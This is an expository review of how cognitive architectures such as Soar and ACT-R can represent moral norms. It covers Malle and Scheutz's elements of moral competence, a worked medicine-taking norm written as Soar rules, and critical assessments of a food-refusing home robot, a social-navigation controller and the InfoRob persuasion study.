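# Moral competence in cognitive architectures: Soar, ACT-R, Clarion, Companion and others

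## What a cognitive architecture is, and what moral competence would ask of it

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories and processes meant to support all of an agent's thinking, whatever its task. Researchers have built them for more than forty years, some to explain how the human mind works, some to make more capable software and robots, and many to do both. Estimates from the late 2010s put the number at about three hundred, though most surveys focus on the same few, among them Soar, ACT-R, Clarion, ICARUS and LIDA. Only a few researchers have applied them to morality. As late as 2017, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz claimed in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* that no cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence.

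### Fixed machinery and loaded knowledge

A cognitive architecture is the part of an agent that stays the same from one task to the next: which memories it has, what form their contents take, how it picks its next step and how it learns. Everything else is knowledge, such as the rules of chess or the way to the kitchen, which a modeller writes in or the agent acquires. The split resembles the one between a computer's hardware and its programs, except that a cognitive architecture also commits its users to one account of how thinking proceeds, which makes some things easy to express and others awkward.

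This matters for any claim about machine morality. If a robot running on Soar refuses to hurt someone, the refusal might come from Soar's own machinery or from a few lines that a programmer wrote for that demonstration, and the two would support very different conclusions about Soar. Published systems often make it hard to tell what belongs to the architecture. For example, Rosie, a robotic agent built in Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors that Soar does not include. A programmer can load almost any norm into almost any architecture as knowledge, so the interesting question is how much the fixed machinery does with it.

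Most of the machinery concerns memory. Working memory is the agent's constantly changing description of its current situation and goals. Long-term memory stores information that lasts. Many architectures divide it into a store of skills (procedural memory) and a store of facts (declarative memory), and some add a record of particular past events. In Soar, ACT-R and many others, the skills are production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory. An example is "if the goal is to make tea and the kettle is empty, then fill the kettle."

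The agent repeats a short loop called the decision cycle. Perception updates working memory, and the architecture compares the conditions of its rules with the contents of working memory. Often several rules match and call for different actions, so the architecture has to choose between them, and the designs differ a good deal in how they do this. The agent then carries out the chosen step, which may be an arm movement or an internal change, such as a new subgoal or a request for a fact from long-term memory. Learning happens alongside this cycle, adding rules and facts or adjusting the numbers attached to them.

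A rule about other people's property cannot fire if working memory records that there is a bottle on the table but not whose bottle it is. The form in which a norm is stored also limits what the agent can do with it. A norm written as a production rule guides the agent's behavior directly, but in a typical production system the agent's other rules cannot read it, so the agent cannot report it or reason about it. If the norm is stored as a fact instead, the agent can include it in an explanation, but the norm has no effect until a rule retrieves it and acts on it.

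Some architectures store knowledge across networks of simple units, as neural networks do, instead of in rules. This helps with learning and perception but makes the knowledge hard to inspect. Hybrid designs such as Clarion combine both approaches.

### Five elements of moral competence

Scheutz and the psychologist Bertram Malle have tried to say what a robot would need to count as morally competent. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) lists five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgment (which they call "moral cognition and affect"), moral decision and action, and moral communication. Their paper from a year earlier, *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, listed four, with the vocabulary combined with the norms.

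Norms come first because the other elements depend on them. In people, norms become active in particular contexts and change as people notice what others expect and punish. They form a loose hierarchy, from concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers) through principles (be polite to the elderly) to values such as respect. The vocabulary includes words for norms, for violations, and for responses to violations, such as blaming, excusing and forgiving.

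Noticing that something bad has happened can be quick. Blaming someone for it is much harder, because it takes information about what the person caused, what they intended and what they could have done instead. Malle and Scheutz use the case of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three quarters of people judge that she did it intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears. If they learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, they judge that it was unintentional, although her visible behaviour is the same. Malle and Scheutz think a robot probably doesn't need emotion to make moral judgments. Emotion matters more when the robot speaks, because a listener may be disturbed to hear it deliver a verdict flatly about a man who hit a child.

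An agent that judges well may still act badly. Young children detect many violations but often have trouble working norms into their own plans, so Malle and Scheutz treat moral action as a separate element. They think it requires reasoned choice, but not free will in any metaphysical sense. The agent must represent its options, look for relevant information, weigh it, and settle on a course that new information can still change. Finally, communication includes explaining one's own actions. People expect reasons that justify an intentional violation and causes that excuse an accidental one, so a robot has to keep track of which of its actions it planned.

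Malle and Scheutz offer this as an account of what ordinary people expect of one another, and say it is not a theory of "true" moral competence. They also hypothesize that people will treat a robot as a moral agent once it has norms and at least one other element, but the paper does not test this. The list is still useful for comparing architectures, mainly because it allows for partial competence. For example, a program might judge stories about other people's conduct but be unable to act on its judgments.

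### The parts of a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, some action in some context, provided that enough people in a community follow it and demand that others do too. A norm therefore has four parts: a behaviour, a context, a deontic status (obligatory, permitted or forbidden) and a community that upholds it.

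The community contributes two facts: what people commonly do (the descriptive side) and what they say should be done (the injunctive side). Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of anyone else, so it is only a widespread preference. Queuing for the coffee is a norm because people both do it and demand it of others. The two sides usually change together, but Malle and colleagues note that people sometimes go on demanding a behaviour that fewer and fewer of them practise.

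Norms depend heavily on context. When the same researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people mentioned applied to only one scene. The finding is preliminary, and asking about scenes one by one may encourage scene-specific answers. But if it is roughly right, a short list of universal rules would miss most of what people count as norms.

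Demands also come in strengths. English runs from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and from "suggested" to "required". To capture this, Malle and colleagues write a norm as

N = D(A, C)

where A is the action, C the context, and D takes a value between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 for what is merely permitted. They prefer this to the more obvious formula "if C, then D(A)", because the ordinary logical conditional behaves badly with obligations. One reason is that such a conditional counts as true whenever its first half is false. For someone who is not in a library, "if you are in a library, you must shout" would come out true. The numbers help with conflicts as well. When every available action breaks some norm, the agent can look for the one that breaks the weaker demand.

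### A running example: the medicine norm

One norm serves to compare the architectures in the sections that follow: *do not take another person's medicine without asking, except in an emergency.*

| Part | In the medicine norm |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Taking medicine without first asking its owner and getting a yes |
| Context | The medicine belongs to someone other than the person taking it |
| Deontic status | Forbidden |
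| Exception | In an emergency, when someone faces serious harm that the medicine could prevent, the prohibition lapses and taking it is permitted |
| Community | People who share a home or a ward, who mostly keep to this and demand it of one another |

The exception makes the norm defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but can be overridden. The exception only lifts the prohibition, but if an emergency also makes it obligatory to take the medicine, that obligation comes from a different norm about helping people in danger. The wording also leaves some questions open, such as whether the exception still applies when the owner is in the room and could be asked. Later sections show how each architecture could represent this norm. Those encodings are illustrations written for this report and do not come from the published systems.

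A neighbouring case shows why the exception deserves a place of its own. In 2014 Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, described a care robot whose patient wakes in severe pain and asks for pain medication. The robot must keep the patient's pain low. It must also get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any drug, and the connection is down. Writing O for "it is obligatory that", its two norms are:

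- if the patient is in pain, O(give the drug)
- if there is no permission, O(do not give the drug)

Both conditions hold, so the robot has two obligations but cannot meet both. Scheutz and Malle suggest resolving the conflict with Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". Because the robot cannot reach the supervisor, it has no duty to obtain permission, and it may then also drop the ban on acting without permission.

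The second step does not follow. Kant's principle cancels duties that are impossible to fulfil, and the robot can refrain from giving a drug. The same reasoning would also let the robot give any drug to any patient in pain whenever the network failed. A stated exception with its own conditions is narrower, and another person can check it.

### Why good behaviour does not prove that a norm is there

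A robot may never have taken anyone's medicine because its gripper cannot open bottles, because nobody has left a bottle within its reach, or because its programmer removed the action from its repertoire. In each case, the robot has so far conformed to the norm against taking other people's medicine, but it does not have the norm in any useful sense.

According to Malle and colleagues, an agent has a norm representation if it knows that the community follows an instruction and demands that others follow it. The agent complies with the norm if it also tries to follow the instruction *because* it knows this. In a cognitive architecture, the practical counterpart of a norm representation is a data structure that the agent can apply, inspect, revise and cite.

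Observed behaviour is poor evidence of any of this. This is especially true of prohibitions, because people who respect them typically do nothing an observer could see. Visible behaviour may also express a wish rather than a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Malle and colleagues raise the same objection to programs that learn from rewards or by watching people. Such a program may come to behave well, but it can report only that an action was best in the context, not whether a norm, a desire or a habit made it best. After watching a classroom, it might conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules for pupils. It also cannot recognise a conflict between two norms, because it has no norms to compare.

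A spoken justification is better evidence, though a programmer can attach a stock sentence to a hard-coded refusal. A stronger test is to change the stored norm, say by deleting the emergency exception, and see whether the agent's behavior and explanation both change to match.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

James Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) had drawn a related distinction some years earlier, sorting machines into four kinds. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have good or bad effects, even a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it checks the balance and hands over the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and resolve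 conflicts between principles. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is an adult human. In Moor's phrase, explicit agents act from ethics and not merely according to it. He recommends them as the goal for robot ethics because full agents may never exist and implicit ones are too modest a goal. He concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

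Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents is of little use to a regulator, because applying it requires looking inside systems that are too complex and opaque to understand. They propose an external test, under which an agent is explicitly ethical in a given choice if the best available theory for predicting its behaviour classifies some of the options as ethical, and nobody can guarantee that it will always take one of those. In their example, a robotic floor cleaner is an implicit agent, however clever it is otherwise, if its makers can prove that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. If no proof is available, but it generally avoids doing so by weighing consequences, it can count as explicit.

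The objection is strong against opaque systems but much weaker against symbolic cognitive architectures, whose memory contents a researcher can print out and read. The proposed test also gives an odd result for these architectures, since a small rule-based model that stores, applies and cites a norm would count as merely implicit if someone had listed all its possible runs. Moor's version suits the question of norm representation better, because it concerns what the agent has inside. The cognitive modellers Highstead, West and Schellinck use the terms differently again. For them, an explicit agent has a distinct set of moral functions that check its planned actions, while an implicit agent has its ethics coded into the task along with everything else.

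### The switch and the footbridge

The tests for several of the systems described later are based on two sacrificial dilemmas from moral philosophy, cases in which harming one person would save several. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track, next to a large stranger. Pushing the stranger off would kill him but stop the trolley and save the five. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram to philosophy in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge.

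A utilitarian holds that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone affected. In the simplest version, one multiplies the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure or suffering and adds up the results. One death is better than five, so one should pull the switch and also push the stranger. A deontologist holds that duties and rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of good results. Pushing the stranger is then wrong, because it uses him as a tool for saving the others. Deontologists disagree about the switch. A flat ban on killing rules out pulling it, but many would allow it because the death on the side track is a foreseen side effect that plays no part in saving the five, since the plan would work just as well if that track were empty.

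Most people accept flipping the switch but reject pushing the stranger, and modellers usually try to reproduce this difference. An agent cannot reproduce it by counting deaths, because the numbers are the same in both cases. Its description of the situation has to include more, so Scheutz and Malle ask for representations of action that separate means, ends and side effects. Modellers often write that description by hand. If the input already states that the stranger's death is a means, the program does not have to make the hardest part of the judgment, and we learn less about the architecture from a correct answer.

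## Soar: choosing actions by preference

Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Soar dates from the early 1980s, and its developers have mostly used it to build working agents, including simulated fighter pilots and mobile robots. It has no component for morality, but two of its built-in signals, "require" and "prohibit", closely resemble obligation and prohibition. Whether they amount to that depends on how a Soar agent decides what to do.

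### The decision cycle

Soar treats all deliberate behaviour as choosing and applying *operators*. An operator is an action the agent might take, either in the world (pick up the bottle) or internally (look up where the bottles are kept). Soar's rules only supply knowledge about these options, so every rule whose conditions match can fire at once. In many other rule-based systems, each rule is itself an option, and the system picks one to fire.

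Suppose a household robot is looking for a painkiller for Ben, who has a headache. Anna's bottle is on the table, and there is a shared supply in a cupboard down the hall. One pass through the cycle has five phases:

1. *Input.* New sensor data enters working memory.
2. *Proposal.* Some rules draw conclusions, for example that the bottle is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators, here "take Anna's bottle" and "go to the cupboard". Others add *preferences*, which state how good an operator is, either on its own or compared with another. This continues until no new rules match.
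3. *Decision.* A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
4. *Application.* Rules that match the selected operator carry it out by changing working memory or creating a motor command.
5. *Output.* Soar sends the commands to the motors.

Whatever the rules add in the second phase lasts only while their conditions hold, whereas changes from the fourth phase persist. For example, if Anna puts her bottle in her bag, the proposal to take it from the table disappears without another rule to delete it.

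According to the current Soar manual, the decision procedure goes through the preferences in eight steps and stops as soon as it has a winner or cannot continue.

| Step | Preference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require | A single required operator wins at once, unless a rule also prohibits it |
| 2 | Acceptable | The procedure collects all proposed operators as candidates |
| 3 | Prohibit | Prohibited candidates drop out |
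| 4 | Reject | Rejected candidates drop out |
| 5 | Better, worse | Any candidate that is worse than another drops out |
| 6 | Best | If some candidates are "best", the rest drop out |
| 7 | Worst | "Worst" candidates drop out, unless all are |
| 8 | Indifferent | If the remaining candidates are all equally good, Soar picks one at random, and numeric preferences can bias the pick |

"Prohibit" and "reject" have different effects when another rule requires the same operator. A requirement overrides a rejection, because step 1 comes before step 4 and checks only for prohibitions. If the required operator is prohibited, the procedure halts.

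### Impasses, chunking and rewards

When the preferences do not settle the choice, Soar reaches an *impasse*. In a tie impasse, nothing distinguishes the remaining candidates. In a conflict impasse, one rule ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. A constraint-failure impasse arises when rules require two operators at once, or both require and prohibit the same one. In a no-change impasse, the agent has no operator to select, or has selected one it does not know how to carry out.

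Soar responds to each of these by opening a *substate*, a temporary workspace whose goal is to resolve the impasse. The agent runs the same decision cycle there, so it can plan, search its memory or simulate the outcome of each option. For example, if the robot has no preference between Anna's bottle and the cupboard, it might simulate taking the bottle, predict that Anna will come looking for it, and conclude that the cupboard is better. That conclusion becomes a new preference in the original state and breaks the tie, and Soar deletes the substate.

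Before the reasoning is lost, Soar turns it into a new rule through a process called *chunking*. Soar traces back through the rules that fired in the substate to find which facts in the original state the result depended on (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*). Those facts become the new rule's conditions and the result becomes its action, with variables replacing particular objects where possible. The next time the robot faces a similar choice, the rule fires immediately and no tie occurs.

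The chunk in this example came from a prediction about Anna, though an observer might well take it for a norm because it would steer the robot away from other people's bottles. Chunking keeps the conclusion but not the intermediate steps, so the robot could not use the chunk to explain why the cupboard is better.

Soar can also learn from rewards. Some rules create numeric preferences, where the number estimates how much reward the agent can expect if it selects that operator in that situation. After the operator has run, Soar adjusts the estimate. In one of the standard methods that it supports, the update is

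Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

where Q is the old estimate, r is the reward just received, Q′ is the estimate for the next operator, α is the learning rate and γ sets how much future reward counts. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 0.5 for taking Anna's bottle, and a rule turns her scolding into a reward of −1. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no future reward, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.2(−1 − 0.5) = 0.2. After enough scoldings, the robot will usually go to the cupboard.

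Soar uses these numbers only in the last of the eight steps, after it has removed the prohibited operators, so no expected reward, however large, can make it choose a prohibited action. Laird presents this ordering as a safety advantage, since the agent need not learn by trial and error what its designers could tell it to avoid. The ordering also has the structure of a simple deontological theory.

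### The medicine norm as Soar rules

A modeller could write the ban on taking another person's medicine like this:

```
sp {medicine*prohibit*take
   (state <st> ^self <me> ^operator <op> +)
   (<op> ^name take ^object <med>)
   (<med> ^type medicine ^owner {<who> <> <me>})
  -(<who> ^agreed-to-give <med>)
  -(<st> ^emergency-needing <med>)
   -->
   (<st> ^operator <op> ~)}
```

Words in angle brackets are variables, a minus sign in front of a condition means that working memory contains no such fact, and the tilde in the last line means "prohibit". When the agent is considering taking a medicine that belongs to someone else, the rule prohibits the action if the owner has not agreed and no emergency calls for it.

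A second rule supplies the exception. If someone faces serious harm that a medicine could prevent, the rule records an emergency that calls for that medicine. While that record exists, the ban does not match and its preference disappears. When the danger passes, the record disappears and the ban returns. This handles a defeasible norm neatly, mostly with Soar's built-in mechanisms.

The rule also determines what happens when the robot lacks information. The ban applies if working memory does not show whether Anna agreed, or if the robot has failed to notice an emergency. If working memory does not show who owns the medicine, the ban cannot match and so does not apply. A cautious modeller would therefore add a rule for medicine of unknown ownership. Labels such as "owner" and "emergency" have no built-in meaning in Soar, so these outcomes depend on the modeller and on the perceptual system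 that supplies the facts.

### Are "require" and "prohibit" obligation and prohibition?

The rule covers most of the parts of a norm, but not the community. The behaviour is the operator, the context is in the conditions, the exception is a negated condition, and the tilde gives something like a deontic status. According to the Soar manual, a prohibit preference means that the operator cannot be selected "if the goal is to be achieved", so the demand comes from the agent's own goal. A simulated burglar could use the same preference to avoid setting off an alarm, but that would not be a moral prohibition.

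A programmer could add a record that the household demands this behaviour, but nothing in the decision procedure would use it. Laird rates Soar "partial" on operating within a social community, and says it is unclear whether the limitation comes from the architecture or the agents' knowledge. He also notes that Soar agents have no explicit representation of themselves, so the modeller has to supply even the "self" in the rule above.

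The agent also has trouble citing the norm. Rules can read only working memory, and the only preferences that appear there are the "acceptable" ones. The robot's rules can therefore detect that taking the bottle was an option and that it did something else, but not that a prohibition was the reason. The robot also cannot recover the reason later from episodic memory, Soar's record of past events, which stores only snapshots of working memory.

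The modeller can avoid this by splitting the prohibition into two rules. The first attaches a label to the proposed action, such as "violates the medicine norm", and the second prohibits any action with such a label. Because the label is in working memory, the agent can mention it when Anna asks why it went to the cupboard. Deleting the first rule would remove both the refusal and the explanation, as it should if the rule genuinely represents a norm. But the modeller has to build this arrangement, and a Soar agent runs just as well without it.

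Conflicts between norms are harder to handle. Suppose the modeller forgets the emergency exception and adds a norm of helping, which requires the robot to take the medicine when someone is in danger. In an emergency, one rule now requires the action and another prohibits it. This causes a constraint-failure impasse, which further preferences cannot resolve. The substate describes the impasse, so the agent can at least detect the conflict. To escape, it must change the facts so that one of the rules stops matching. For example, it could ask Anna, and the ban would lapse if she said yes. If she is out, Soar has no built-in way to judge which demand is stronger.

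If the modeller had written the ban with "reject" instead, the requirement to help would always override it, and the robot would not get stuck. Neither "reject" nor "prohibit" has degrees, whereas Malle and colleagues give each norm a strength between 0 and 1. If every available action is prohibited, Soar reaches the same no-change impasse as when nobody has told the agent what to do. A person would look for the least bad option, but a Soar agent would do so only if its designer had ranked the norms with "better" and "worse" preferences or written special rules for the substate. The Penn State help page *What PREFERENCES are* warns programmers that using "require" and "prohibit" is often unwise.

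The rule doesn't help in judging other people, because it applies only to operators that the robot itself is considering. If Ben takes Anna's bottle, his action enters working memory as an observed event, and the rule does not match it. The modeller would have to write the norm a second time as a rule for recognising violations, and keep the two versions consistent.

Substates offer a partial alternative. Laird describes agents that predict what someone else will do by applying their own knowledge as if they were in that person's position. A robot that did this for Ben might predict that he would leave the bottle alone, and then notice that he took it. But it could not tell from the failed prediction whether Ben had broken a norm or merely had different tastes.

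### Refusing food and slowing down in crowds

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2017) used Soar for an explicitly ethical purpose in *Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory*, which presented a home-service robot that responds to food requests from simulated family members. Wojciech Hajdas (2025) reviewed it alongside eight other systems in *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* By his account, the robot receives health data about the users, calculates a utility for each possible response and picks the one with the highest utility. It may obey, refuse, or partly obey by suggesting a different food. The design also draws on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which put protecting humans above obeying them.

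The robot passed its test if it ranked the available actions and selected the one with the highest utility. Passing shows that the program worked as written, but not that the utilities were right. Hajdas found no formal validation procedure in the paper. An outside check might have involved asking dietitians whether the refusals were sensible, or family members whether they thought the robot was entitled to refuse.

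A utility ranking also handles the medicine case differently from a ban. Taking Anna's bottle would count as a harm, and Ben's relief as a benefit. A real emergency would outweigh the harm, so the robot would do the right thing without needing a separate exception. But a bad enough headache might outweigh it too, and the robot would then take the bottle without asking. Adjusting the numbers could prevent this in any particular case, but the robot would still have no record that anyone forbids the action.

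The same group extended the idea. In *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot*, Van Dang, Jun and colleagues (2018) added rules for emergencies, with priority values that depend on the family's circumstances and the emergency's level. In *Implementation of a Refusable Human-Robot Interaction Task with Humanoid Robot*, Dang, Tran and colleagues connected Soar to a humanoid robot that can refuse spoken commands.

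A more recent project, *Social Navigation Using Soar* (Badr Essabri, 2025), applied Soar to everyday manners and measured the results in more detail. Its controller guides a simulated robot that follows a person through an office. Soar sets the robot's target position and maximum speed, and ordinary navigation software does the rest. The robot may travel at up to 1 metre per second when the person is more than 4 metres ahead, but only 0.4 metres per second in a crowd, defined as more than two people within 5 metres. When both rules apply, a preference ranks the crowd rule higher.

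Essabri compared this controller with two versions of the navigation software that had fixed speed limits, running each system three times per scenario. The version limited to 0.4 metres per second fell far behind. The one limited to 1 metre per second kept up, but in most scenarios it was too fast for over 60% of the time it should have been moving slowly. The Soar version kept up about as well and broke the slow limit only briefly, while changing speed. However, its speed changes were abrupt, which people may find uncomfortable.

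These figures show that preferences can make behaviour fit the context. They are weaker evidence that the behaviour was socially acceptable, because Essabri took the limits from earlier research and used the same 0.4 limit both to control the robot and to score it. He calls the system a proof of concept and notes that a designer setting preferences by hand has to consider every pair of operators. Nine operators make 36 pairs, although many of those can never occur together. The rules output only a position and a speed, so the robot slows down in a crowd without any stored statement that people expect it to.

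### Could someone teach a norm to Rosie?

Writing every norm by hand would be slow, and a robot in a new household would need to learn the norms of that household. Rosie, the Soar agent mentioned earlier, learns new tasks from a human teacher who instructs it in a restricted form of English. By 2022 it had learned more than 60 games and puzzles, as well as mobile robot tasks such as deliveries and patrols.

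Rosie starts with a small stock of knowledge, which Laird, Mohan and colleagues list in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*: primitive actions such as picking up a block, the fact that objects have colours, sizes and shapes, and some basic spatial relations. The teacher builds on this knowledge. If the teacher says "store the box in the pantry" and Rosie does not know the word "store", it starts a conversation to learn the task. It can learn the goal, the valid actions, the states that count as failure and advice on how to do the task well.

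Rosie first stores the definition of a task in semantic memory, Soar's long-term store of facts. To perform the task, it retrieves the definition and interprets it step by step. Chunking then compiles this slow process into rules, so with practice Rosie no longer needs to consult the definition.

Failure states are the closest thing here to prohibitions. Rosie can learn the river-crossing puzzle Missionaries and Cannibals, in which the player fails if the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The rule "You have failed if you are holding someone else's medicine without their consent" has a similar form. Rosie would also need to learn what "someone else's" means. It can't see ownership the way it sees colour and shape, so the teacher would have to tell it who owns what, and it would have to remember.

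However, a failure state belongs to a particular task, while the medicine norm should hold whether the robot is cleaning, fetching or patrolling. Laird and colleagues report that Rosie's knowledge transfers to new tasks that share concepts, actions or constraints with old ones. A norm must also apply in tasks where nobody has mentioned it. Rosie also learns from one instructor, so it cannot distinguish a demand that the whole household makes from that person's own wish. Someone extending Rosie could store norms separately from tasks, record who upholds each norm, and add general rules that check every proposed action against the norms.

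Chunking would then cause a problem if the norm changed. Suppose the robot retrieves the medicine norm in a substate, checks an action against it and returns a prohibition. The resulting chunk keeps only the conditions that were present in the original state, so it issues the same prohibition without retrieving the stored norm. If the household later adds an exception, the entry in semantic memory will change but the old chunk will keep firing. The robot could then state the new norm while still following the old one. A modeller could avoid this by keeping the norm in the original state, so that the chunk has to test for it, or by turning chunking off for norms, which would make the robot somewhat slower.

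*NL2GenSym* (2025) takes a different approach to instruction, using language models to generate Soar rules from natural language. In principle, a household could describe its norms in ordinary sentences and have the model write the rules. But if a norm entered the agent only as a production rule, the robot could follow it but not cite it, as with the hand-written ban above. For the robot to cite the norm, the model would also have to write a readable version into memory, and the rules would have to depend on that version.

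## ACT-R: memory, utility and a storytelling robot

ACT-R, short for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational, is the cognitive architecture that psychologists use most. There are about 1,000 publications on it, according to *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024). ACT-R is mainly meant to reproduce human behaviour, including people's mistakes and the time they take.

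ACT-R has nothing like Soar's "prohibit", which removes an action before the agent weighs its options. A modeller can store a norm in ACT-R as a fact or as a rule. A fact has an *activation*, which reflects how recently and how often the agent has used it, and a rule has a *utility*, which reflects how well it has worked. Whether the agent follows the norm depends largely on that number. Both numbers change with experience, which suits ordinary facts and skills but causes trouble for a norm that should hold even if it is rarely needed.

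### Buffers, chunks and productions

ACT-R consists of modules for tasks such as seeing, moving and remembering. Each module communicates with the rest through a *buffer*, which holds one record, called a *chunk*, at a time. A chunk consists of labelled slots with values, such as "owner: Anna". In Soar, "chunk" instead means a learned rule.

The buffers together make up the agent's working memory, which is limited in size. Soar's working memory can grow to any size, and Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, considers this the most important difference between the two working memories. An ACT-R agent has to keep most of what it knows in declarative memory and fetch it one chunk at a time.

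A production rule matches a pattern in the buffers, then changes a buffer or sends a command to a module. Only one production fires at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds. Using a stored fact takes two productions, one to request it from declarative memory and another to read it when it arrives and act on it.

### Activation: which fact comes to mind

When a production requests a fact, ACT-R looks for chunks that match the request and retrieves the one with the highest activation. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, sets out the standard equations, to which ACT-R models usually add a noise term:

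A<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> W<sub>j</sub>S<sub>ji</sub> + ε

B<sub>i</sub> = ln( Σ<sub>k</sub> t<sub>k</sub><sup>−d</sup> )

- A<sub>i</sub> is the activation of chunk i.
- B<sub>i</sub> is its *base level*. The sum runs over every past use of the chunk, t<sub>k</sub> is the time since the k-th use, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5.
- The second term is *spreading activation*, the boost that a chunk gets from the current context. Here j runs over the items in the agent's current goal. W<sub>j</sub> is the attention given to item j, usually an equal share of a fixed total. S<sub>ji</sub> is the strength of the association from j to i, roughly the logarithm of how much likelier the agent is to need i when j is present.
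- ε is random noise.

If no matching chunk's activation reaches a set threshold, the retrieval fails. A successful retrieval takes F·e<sup>−A</sup> seconds, where A is the chunk's activation and F is a scaling constant, so weaker memories take longer to retrieve. Retrieving a chunk also strengthens it, because ACT-R counts another use when the chunk leaves the buffer and merges with the copy in memory.

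The base level estimates how likely the agent is to need a fact again. It has no term for the harm that failing to remember the fact would cause.

### Utility: which rule wins

When several productions match, ACT-R adds noise to their utilities and fires the one with the highest total. A reward then updates every production that has fired recently. The course page *Introduction to ACT R* gives the rule as

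U ← U + α(R − Δt − U)

where U is the production's utility, α is the learning rate (0.2 by default), R is the reward and Δt is the time between the production's firing and the reward. The utility moves a fifth of the way towards R − Δt each time, so productions that lead to rewards quickly gain on slower ones.

The agent cannot inspect either number. Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's knowledge and the architecture's bookkeeping about that knowledge. An agent can notice that a fact was slow to retrieve and can rehearse a fact to strengthen it, but none of its productions can test whether a norm's activation has dropped too low.

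### A robot that argues for masks

*A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R* (Augello, Città and colleagues, 2021) describes InfoRob, a robot that uses ACT-R to talk to people about COVID-19. InfoRob tries to persuade them to get vaccinated and to follow rules such as wearing a mask. Pandemic restrictions kept volunteers out of the laboratory, so the researchers tested a simulated robot on a web page.

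InfoRob keeps a record of the conversation, including the current topic, how much the user knows about it and whether the user intends to follow the rule. It also has a set of *needs*, such as greeting a new user or finding out what the user intends. Production rules update the record after each answer and determine which needs remain unmet. An unmet need triggers a suitable kind of reply.

In the paper's example, a user still does not want to wear a mask after hearing the basic facts. This creates a need to argue, and the robot picks one of three persuasive techniques at random:

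- an appeal to what most people think
- an appeal to an authority whose fame comes from another field
- *framing*, which means wording the facts to push the listener towards one conclusion

Here the robot picks framing and warns that going without a mask raises the risk of infection by 80%. Drama is needed next, so it asks the user to imagine being allergic to mask material. If the user is still unwilling, an "open-minded" robot suggests keeping a distance and washing hands often instead. The other version of the robot doesn't offer an alternative.

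This open-mindedness is the ethical part of the design. It comes from virtue ethics, the tradition, going back to Aristotle, of asking what kind of person to be, whereas utilitarians and deontologists ask which action is right. Augello and colleagues draw on a branch concerned with argument, in which a good arguer takes other people's views seriously.

InfoRob models open-mindedness only in a limited way. Augello and colleagues explain that, for Aristotle, people acquire virtues by habit. ACT-R has learning mechanisms that could model this, but the program turns open-mindedness on or off at random before each conversation. Its persuasive techniques also fit badly with open-mindedness. The researchers chose them because listeners tend to process them quickly, without much deliberation, whereas an open-minded arguer would presumably want the listener to think. They leave open when a robot may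 legitimately use such techniques.

It is also hard to tell how much ACT-R contributed. Augello and colleagues chose it partly for spreading activation, which they say allows flexible decisions "in principle". But in the published example, hand-written needs and random draws account for the choices. The paper does not compare InfoRob with the same dialogue on simpler software.

### What 63 people made of it

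The study had 63 participants, 23 men and 40 women, recruited mainly through Facebook groups and WhatsApp. Each talked to the robot in Italian and then answered a questionnaire, mostly on scales from 1 to 10. They rated the interaction 8.79 on average, and gave 7.65 when asked whether such a system could raise awareness of important issues.

The researchers had tried to recruit sceptics, but only four people disagreed with wearing a mask and seven with getting vaccinated. The robot used its persuasive techniques only on sceptics, so each technique reached very few people. Sceptics who heard the framing argument or the appeal to authority agreed more with the corresponding statement than those who did not. The appeal to the majority seemed to have the opposite effect. Augello and colleagues accept that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

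The ethical setting applied to everyone. In the questionnaire, participants rated whether taking the perspective of an allergic person had helped them reconsider their views. Those who had talked to the open-minded robot gave an average rating above 7.5, higher than the others. Augello and colleagues conclude that storytelling makes the dialogue more persuasive only when the robot follows virtue ethics.

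The evidence does not support such a strong claim. The paper gives no statistical test of the difference. The open-minded robot could also offer practical advice that the other robot left out, and this alone might explain the higher scores. Most participants already accepted the rules, so it is unclear what they were reconsidering. Participants also answered a question about whether the robot seemed willing to take the user's needs into account. Their answers would have been a direct check on open-mindedness, but the paper does not report them by version.

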